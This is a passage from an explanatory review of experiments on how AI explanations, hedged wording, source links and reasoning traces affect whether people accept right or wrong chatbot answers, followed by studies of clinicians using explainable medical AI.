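4. Show them the chatbot's answer with the display, and let them change their minds.
5. For each display, count how often people accept right answers and, separately, how often they accept wrong ones.

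### What a first answer adds

Suppose one person goes through 100 yes-or-no questions in this way, with these invented results:

| Person's first answer | Chatbot's answer | Questions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 |

The person's final answer matches the chatbot's in 24 of the 30 cases where the chatbot is wrong. In 15 of those 24, the person had already made the same mistake, so the chatbot misled them only nine times. A test that records only final answers can't distinguish these cases and would suggest 80% over-reliance.

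Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that use the person's first answer. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the system's answer when they start out wrong and the system is right (20 of 25 cases, or 80%). Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they start out right and the system is wrong (6 of 15, or 40%). This person usually takes good advice but is poor at resisting bad advice. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 recorded a first answer, but only about half used these measures.

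Asking for a first answer also changes how people respond to the advice that follows. Some designers use this step, which they call "cognitive forcing", to make people think before they see the advice. A test that includes it may therefore find less over-reliance than the chatbot would cause in ordinary use. Earlier advice can also affect first answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was gone.

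### Why a rise in trust proves nothing

Suppose a new display makes people accept 80% of a chatbot's right answers instead of 70%, and 60% of its wrong answers instead of 50%. They trust the chatbot more, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Users' accuracy may even improve. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the share of yes-or-no questions they get right rises from 68% to 76%, simply because they agree with it more often. If it is right only half the time, their accuracy stays at 60%. This is why the test includes so many wrong answers. The drawback is that people see far more mistakes than they would with a real chatbot, which could make them more suspicious than usual.

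Trust can also fall without a significant change in behaviour. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, an interface that splits a language model's answer into separate claims and shows which of them the source papers support. Twenty-six researchers edited text from the model, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but they didn't change its text significantly more. Checking everything was hard work, and they had little time. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that the interface reduced over-reliance.

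### Early experiments

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that in nearly all of them the system would have done even better alone. In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy on guessing people's income bracket, participants alone were right 65% of the time, the model 75%, and the two together 73%. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have done better than the average participant, so the experiment could reveal little about whether participants used good judgement.

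Zhang and colleagues also found that displaying confidence scores brought trust closer to the model's accuracy but did not improve decisions. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) summarise the study as showing that people could not tell right answers from wrong ones when the scores were similar.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the model was about as good as the participants. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the model got 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence got 89%. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the model got 88%.

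That flat average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer tended to raise accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes themselves.

The researchers also tried showing people an argument for a second answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model's unsure answers less often but didn't get more of those questions right, because they could suspect an answer was wrong without knowing the right one.

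Raees and Papangelis summarise an account by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which people go along with wrong advice when checking it takes more effort than a right answer is worth to them. For example, people are more careful about an email to their boss than about the mood of a tweet. If this is right, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking easier. Highlighting words in a review hardly makes checking easier, because the reader still has to read the review.

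### Longer explanations and hedged wording

Chatbots explain their answers in fluent prose, which gives people more information than highlighted words but can also impress them more. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the US to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

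The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities. These are the AUCs (0.5 is guessing):

| Source of the confidence score | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People who read its explanation | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities were fairly informative about which answers were right, but very little of that information reached the readers. Readers were also far too confident on the multiple-choice questions.

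A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, and the shortest version was a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident when the text was longer, but they were no better at spotting mistakes. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

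Hedging had a strong effect too, so the researchers looked at what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. From the answers they had already collected, they kept those where "not sure" had happened to go with a low probability, "somewhat sure" with a middling one and "sure" with a high one. In these cases people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. (No participant saw only matched wording, so this is a simulation.)

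However, matched wording did not make people more accurate when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. They had no way to look anything up, but the person with diabetes can ask a pharmacist, so knowing when to doubt the chatbot could be enough.

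The exact phrase matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with a given phrase:

| Opening phrase | Answers that people relied on |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" differ by 16 percentage points, though a developer might well treat them as the same. The grammatical person of a hedge may matter too. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but...". First-person hedges made people agree with the system less and raised their accuracy, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects,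 which were not statistically significant.

Hedges can help only if they appear on the doubtful answers. Liu and Cohan's tests suggest that models don't hedge consistently enough for this, so the software would have to choose the hedge based on a calibrated score.

### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 participants answer yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from Theta, a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

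| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This happened because the researchers took the questions from books of odd facts and kept only those that most people got wrong in a pilot test, so the wrong answers tended to sound more likely.

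Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Only sources clearly increased acceptance of right answers while reducing acceptance of wrong ones. Sources also made people more confident, including when the answer was wrong (5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.9 with no sources or explanation). All the links were real and most of the pages were accurate, so the experiment can't show the effect of citing pages that don't exist or don't support the answer, as chatbots sometimes do.

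Some of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that revealed the mistake. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with a contradiction like this, compared with 83% of those with a consistent explanation. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

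### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues tested how people judge answers from a current reasoning model, DeepSeek R1. The participants had finished high school and were given mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight of the model's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

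The study had five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, which may not describe how the model reached its answer. The third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument that another model had written afterwards to support the answer. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | "False trust" |
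|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Other figures in the paper imply slightly different acceptance rates for wrong answers, about 53% with the answer alone and 55% with a trace. Either way, the trace made little difference. The argument for the answer raised the rate by a few points, and the two-sided arguments lowered it.

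The paper's conclusions are harder to accept. Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. But they define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and by that measure the group with no explanation did worst. This share can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw only the answer would accept 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so 47% of what they accepted would be wrong. People who saw the one-sided argument would accept 74 right ones and 58 wrong ones, which is four more wrong answers but a lower share, 44%.

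The right measure depends on the situation. If accepting a wrong answer about medicines could put someone in hospital, the number of wrong answers people accept is the measure that matters, and the one-sided argument looks harmful. The argument looks like a small improvement if people will act on whatever they accept and missing a right answer also does them some harm.

Palod and colleagues attribute the high false trust in the answer-only group to limited knowledge, which left people unable to judge the answers without help. That may be true, but if so, the explanations helped. People who saw the reasoning trace made as many correct judgements as those who saw two-sided arguments, accepting more right answers but rejecting fewer wrong ones. The paper nevertheless describes two-sided arguments as the only display that made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

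The groups are also too small to settle any of this. Each made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The 7-point drop with two-sided arguments has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the real margin is wider because each person made four of those judgements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, the experiment would need over 700 independent judgements of wrong answers per group, or about 180 people per group. The main text has no significance tests. Two-sided arguments are a promising idea worth testing on a larger scale.

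Helpfulness ratings can also mislead. A company that chose its display by these ratings would have picked the one-sided argument, which led users to accept the most wrong answers. In 83% of cases, people said this argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. The figure for the actual reasoning trace was 56.5%. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't.

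### Confidence without accuracy, and an exception

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an answer from that of its explanation by revealing them one at a time. Twenty-seven people solved puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heat map.

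| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer made people more accurate but no more confident, while the explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. People may also misjudge how well they have done overall. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues that Koch describes, 246 people solved LSAT-style problems with a language model's help. They scored about 3 points higher than people normally do without it, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

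Cohen and colleagues then compared ways of displaying the AI's advice on the same kind of puzzle, with 20 people in each group and an AI that was right 60% of the time. Showing the AI's answer more than doubled people's accuracy, from 25% to over 50%. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the probability of each option didn't change accuracy significantly. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the written explanation found the right answer 16% of the time, compared with 38% for those who saw the probabilities, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The comparison isn't quite fair because the wrong answers didn't all come from the same AI model.

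On LSAT questions the result was very different. These are the figures for four groups of 20 people, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time:

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

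People with ChatGPT-5's explanations did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and were the only group to beat the AI alone. One likely reason is that LSAT arguments are written in words, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the question and notice where it goes wrong. A paragraph about a visual pattern is hard to match to the picture. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' idea about the effort of checking. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment and were at most two sentences long, which may have given readers less to check.

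The groups were small here too, though the difference in accuracy was large. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and corrected answers, so one is probably a copying error.

### Explaining the doubt instead of the verdict

Most explanations give reasons for a model's answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis Jingyi Sun submitted in July 2026, includes a method that instead explains why a model is unsure. The software finds passages in the evidence that support or contradict a claim, and the model then describes how each passage affected its certainty.

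In *Show me the evidence*, which is also a chapter of the thesis, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on 208 people. Each person saw eight claims of the kind fact-checkers deal with, each with an AI verdict of true or false, a certainty score and two documents they could open on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the uncertainty, another saw an explanation of the verdict, and the third saw no explanation. Participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

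| Display | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The groups differed in the direction the researchers had hoped for, but the differences were small and not significant. The gap between right and wrong verdicts was about the same in all three groups, at 37 to 39 points. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing.

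The certainty scores probably didn't help. In one example, the system judges a claim false "with 31% certainty". Since there are only two possible verdicts, a reader could reasonably take this to mean the claim is probably true.

People in all three groups relied mainly on the documents. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and participants named the evidence as a basis for their decision more often than anything else on the screen. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, but with one, only 55–57% did. People separated right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well either way, so reading less may have done no harm. The experiment had no group without documents, so it can't show how much the documents improved people's decisions.

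### Who benefits, and how long it takes

In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source link. Those who did click spent 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1. When Theta was wrong, they found the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links and didn't click. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links probably don't explain the whole difference. On average, adding sources to a bare answer added 11 seconds when Theta was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, which means much of the extra time went to answers that needed checking. Warren and colleagues got far more people to read the evidence by putting it on the same screen, although their instructions and task may have helped too.

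Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the chatbot is right. If people behaved as they did with Theta, they would be slightly more accurate with sources alone (53%) than with sources and an explanation (52%) when half the chatbot's answers are right. When 90% are right, they would be more accurate with the explanation (74%) than without it (69%), because rejecting right answers becomes the more common mistake. The two displays would give equal accuracy when about 57% of the answers are right. In practice, people would probably also learn to trust a better chatbot more.

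An explanation that helps one user can hinder another. Palod and colleagues asked people how well they knew each problem. Those who couldn't solve it judged 47% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 57% with arguments on both sides and 59% with the reasoning trace. Those who said they knew the solution judged 80% correctly from the answer alone, but only 62% with two-sided arguments. A good argument against a right answer may make people doubt what they already know, but few participants knew the solutions, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

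People who know a subject well may have more trouble accepting good advice than rejecting bad advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in a tournament. Teams gave a first answer, then saw suggestions from two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, before making a final decision. Teams failed to accept a correct suggestion in 3.9% of cases and replaced their own correct answer with a wrong one in 1.7%. When one of the AI systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the correct one 64.5% of the time.

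When the players and an AI system disagreed, the system's confidence score was hardly better than chance at showing who was right. Explanations that quoted specific clues from the question worked better, and made teams 12% more likely to give up a wrong answer. A player can check such a clue in seconds by looking back at the question.

Other ways of slowing people down have helped less for the time they take. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a comparison by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which marking uncertain words, or withholding the direct answer, led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Both methods often took people more time, and neither reliably improved appropriate reliance, because people who become warier of everything also reject good advice.

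## How professionals use explanations in their decisions

Most participants in the experiments on explanations so far had no training in the task. Professionals might use explanations better, because they can compare them with what they already know about the case. Most tests of this idea come from medicine.

### Ten clinicians and a prototype model

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetrics doctor to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart. Here they had to judge by eye, which nobody trains them to do. The study had three stages, at least a day apart:

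1. The clinicians estimated the age from 65 images without help.
2. They did so again with a model's estimate, a range of about two weeks, beside each image.
3. They also saw the model's explanation, which matched parts of the image with similar parts of training images.

This was a prototype model, so the comparisons in the explanation were steps in its own calculation. The researchers simplified the model until four comparisons covered, on average, 80% of its reasoning.

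| | Alone | With the estimate | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Reliance counted as appropriate if a clinician moved towards the model's estimate, even slightly, when it was better than their own first estimate, and didn't when it was worse.

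The model's estimate clearly helped, but the further gains in accuracy and appropriate reliance from the explanation were not statistically significant. The significance test didn't account for the same people taking part in every stage. Comparing each clinician's error with their own earlier error is more sensitive, but the plausible change in error still ranges from a reduction of about 4.5 days to an increase of about 1.7 days. With only ten people, the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

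The averages hide very different reactions. These are four of the ten clinicians:

| Change in error with the explanation | Answers within the model's range | Comment on the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| −7.1 days | 49% → 98% | "improved my level of trust and understanding" |
| −7.1 days | 29% → 37% | "on occasions, it was completely off" |
| +0.4 days | 100% → 100% | "I did not find them particularly useful" |
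| +4.4 days | 97% → 69% | "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" |

Six clinicians improved and four got worse. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't have chosen in advance which clinicians should see the explanations.

The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by always copying its estimates. Their more common mistake was ignoring good advice, and a faithful explanation did not reliably correct that. Building the explanation into the model didn't make it easy to use. None of the clinicians had used heat maps to analyse images before, and several found the comparisons confusing. Longer practice might help, but the study didn't test this.

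### What counts as a benefit

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34.

These studies mostly measured trust with rating scales, and as with the chatbot displays, a rise in trust doesn't show that the trust was justified. In one study of six clinicians, explanations raised confidence in both the model's correct and incorrect predictions. Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations protect people from wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results.

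The performance results have a different problem, which is that an improvement may come mostly from the AI system's prediction rather than its explanation. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the system's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map was not significant. Of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of the heat map, 31% were wrong.

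To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare a prediction that comes with the explanation to the same prediction without it. If the researchers had left out the middle condition, the heat map would have seemed to add all 6 points. The fetal-age study would have had the same problem, since the model's estimate alone accounts for 7.8 days of the 9.2-day reduction in error.

About two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer evaluators, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of all the studies as having a high risk of bias.

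They found more promising results for explanations based on examples or medical concepts than for heat maps. But their strongest evidence for examples is an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts. It compared heat maps with altered images that would have changed the model's answer. The prototypes in the fetal-age study, which are also examples, added little.

### Does experience protect people from wrong advice?

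Experience seems to help in some settings. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues compared members of the public with primary care doctors. Experienced doctors benefited from the AI system whether or not it was right. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong output with an explanation is most likely to mislead people with the least medical knowledge. But when the AI system's suggestion came first, both groups did worse on the cases it got wrong. It may therefore be safer for doctors to diagnose before seeing the suggestion.

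In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions and paid them for correct answers. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI system was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at any level of AI accuracy, explanations would improve the students' average accuracy whenever the system was right more than about 52% of the time. At 90%, the gain would be 3.4 points. But the extra mistakes would all affect patients whom the system had misdiagnosed, who depend on the doctor to notice the error.

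Written explanations may be especially risky. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays, with one of three types of explanation or none. Written explanations led them to rely too much on the AI. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have mainly checked whether language models' diagnoses are right, and have neglected how the models' explanations influence doctors.

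The problem also occurs outside medicine. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports on research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which found that explanations can lead to worse decisions than a recommendation alone.

*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) found that people did better at visual inspection when AI advice came with heat maps than when it came without them. This held in two experiments, one with workers from an electronics factory and one with medical experts. One likely reason is that an inspector can look at the marked spot and see at once whether there is a defect. A heat map may be less useful when the whole image matters, as in judging the age of a fetus.

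### Conflicting explanations of the same alert

When explanation methods disagree, clinicians may see only one of the results. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed such disagreements to seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The alerts came from a model that predicts whether a patient will get worse, up to eight hours ahead.

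For each of two patients, the clinicians saw two lists of the three main factors behind the alert, one from each of two methods. For the first patient, one list put the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm at the top, and the other left it out. For the second, both lists included it but ranked it differently.

The conflicts didn't bother most of the clinicians much. They would examine the patient anyway, and they cared more about whether the alert was right. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". However, three of the 14 said ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

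This is reasonable if an alert only prompts someone to go to the bedside. But the model was right about both patients, so the study can't show whether a poor explanation would make a false alarm harder to recognise or lead someone to check the wrong thing. The findings also come from interviews about a prototype, not from observations of care. The clinicians expected explanations to matter most to junior staff and people new to a tool, and to matter less once people had seen the tool work.

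### Evidence from systems in use

Very little evidence comes from systems in routine use. Only four of the 51 studies in the imaging review took place in real or nearly real clinical work. The review found none that measured patient outcomes or tracked whether clinicians' reliance improved over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a broader review of 140 studies, likewise found that most measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

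One of the four imaging studies took place in emergency departments in San Diego early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) gave doctors chest X-rays with a coloured map of likely pneumonia and asked them about 202 of the X-rays. In 41 cases (20%), doctors said the map had contributed to their decisions, including 12 treatment plans and six final diagnoses. Some also ordered COVID-19 tests because of the map, and some of those tests came back positive.

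The imaging review describes this study as finding no change in doctors' decisions, which contradicts the doctors' survey answers. But these answers are weak evidence of a benefit, because doctors could decline the survey and there was no comparison group. The map also showed the probability of pneumonia at each point, so it was both the model's prediction and its explanation, and the study can't separate the effects of the two.

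Since December 2022, Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has used a model that recommends insulin doses with explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test of the model with eight clinicians and 40 patient records. Junior clinicians chose doses more accurately when they used the system with explanations. Senior clinicians hardly improved, but both groups became more confident.

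The way the team produced these explanations could hide mistakes in the dosing model. They started with a method related to SHAP that also scores pairs of factors, then added constraints until the results agreed with medical knowledge. This makes the explanations more plausible, but if the model had learned a false rule like the one about asthma and pneumonia, doctors might see a textbook reason instead of that rule.

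DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) made the most direct field comparison of readable and unreadable models in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. They studied employees at a fashion company who decided how many products to send to each store. Some used a readable model and others an unreadable one that performed about as well. When employees felt very uncertain, those with the unreadable model accepted more of its recommendations and made better decisions.

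Interviews suggested that people overruled the readable model because they overestimated how well they understood the business. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". The interviews also suggested that people were more willing to accept an unreadable model if respected colleagues had helped develop and test it, so readability may not explain the whole difference.

This is compatible with the pneumonia case, where researchers and doctors could correct a single false rule that applied to every patient with asthma. The company's employees were instead overruling individual recommendations, often with less information than they thought they had.

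### Validation or explanation?

Ghassemi and colleagues, quoted by Nicolson and colleagues, argue that "rigorous internal and external validation" is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. This means thoroughly testing a model on data like those used to build it and on data from elsewhere. One of the ten clinicians took the same view, writing that proof of accuracy "is as much explanation as I need". That clinician always stayed within the model's range, which was a good policy because the model was much more accurate than the people using it.

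Validation measures a model's average accuracy, but a clinician has to decide about one patient. If an alert is right for 90 patients in 100, that figure doesn't tell a nurse whether their patient is one of the other ten. An explanation can help. If it lists low oxygen as the main reason for the alert, and the nurse sees that the sensor has slipped off the patient's finger, they have good reason to doubt the alert. The explanation shows the nurse that the slipped sensor, which the model has no information about, could have caused it. This works only if the explanation is faithful, because a list that wrongly put temperature first would hide the problem.

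Some clinicians want explanations mainly when they disagree with the model. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician would open the explanation only if the model's risk estimate didn't match their own. This saves time, but if the clinician and the model make the same mistake, the clinician won't look at the explanation.

Having to judge individual cases also doesn't make people good at it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The study didn't test explanations, but it shows that an explanation has to help people recognise when the model is wrong, not just make them more willing to use their own judgement.

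A hospital can check this during validation by giving its staff the same kind of test that the chatbot's maker would run on users. Once the system is in use, the hospital can record when staff overrule it and check later whether they were right.

Clinicians may want evidence of how well a model performs as well as explanations of its predictions. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a model on invented patient records. The psychologists valued seeing the model's uncertainty and the reasons for and against each prediction, but they also asked for ongoing data on its performance. They would rely on it only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, and only with safeguards, such as a warning when a patient might be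 suicidal.
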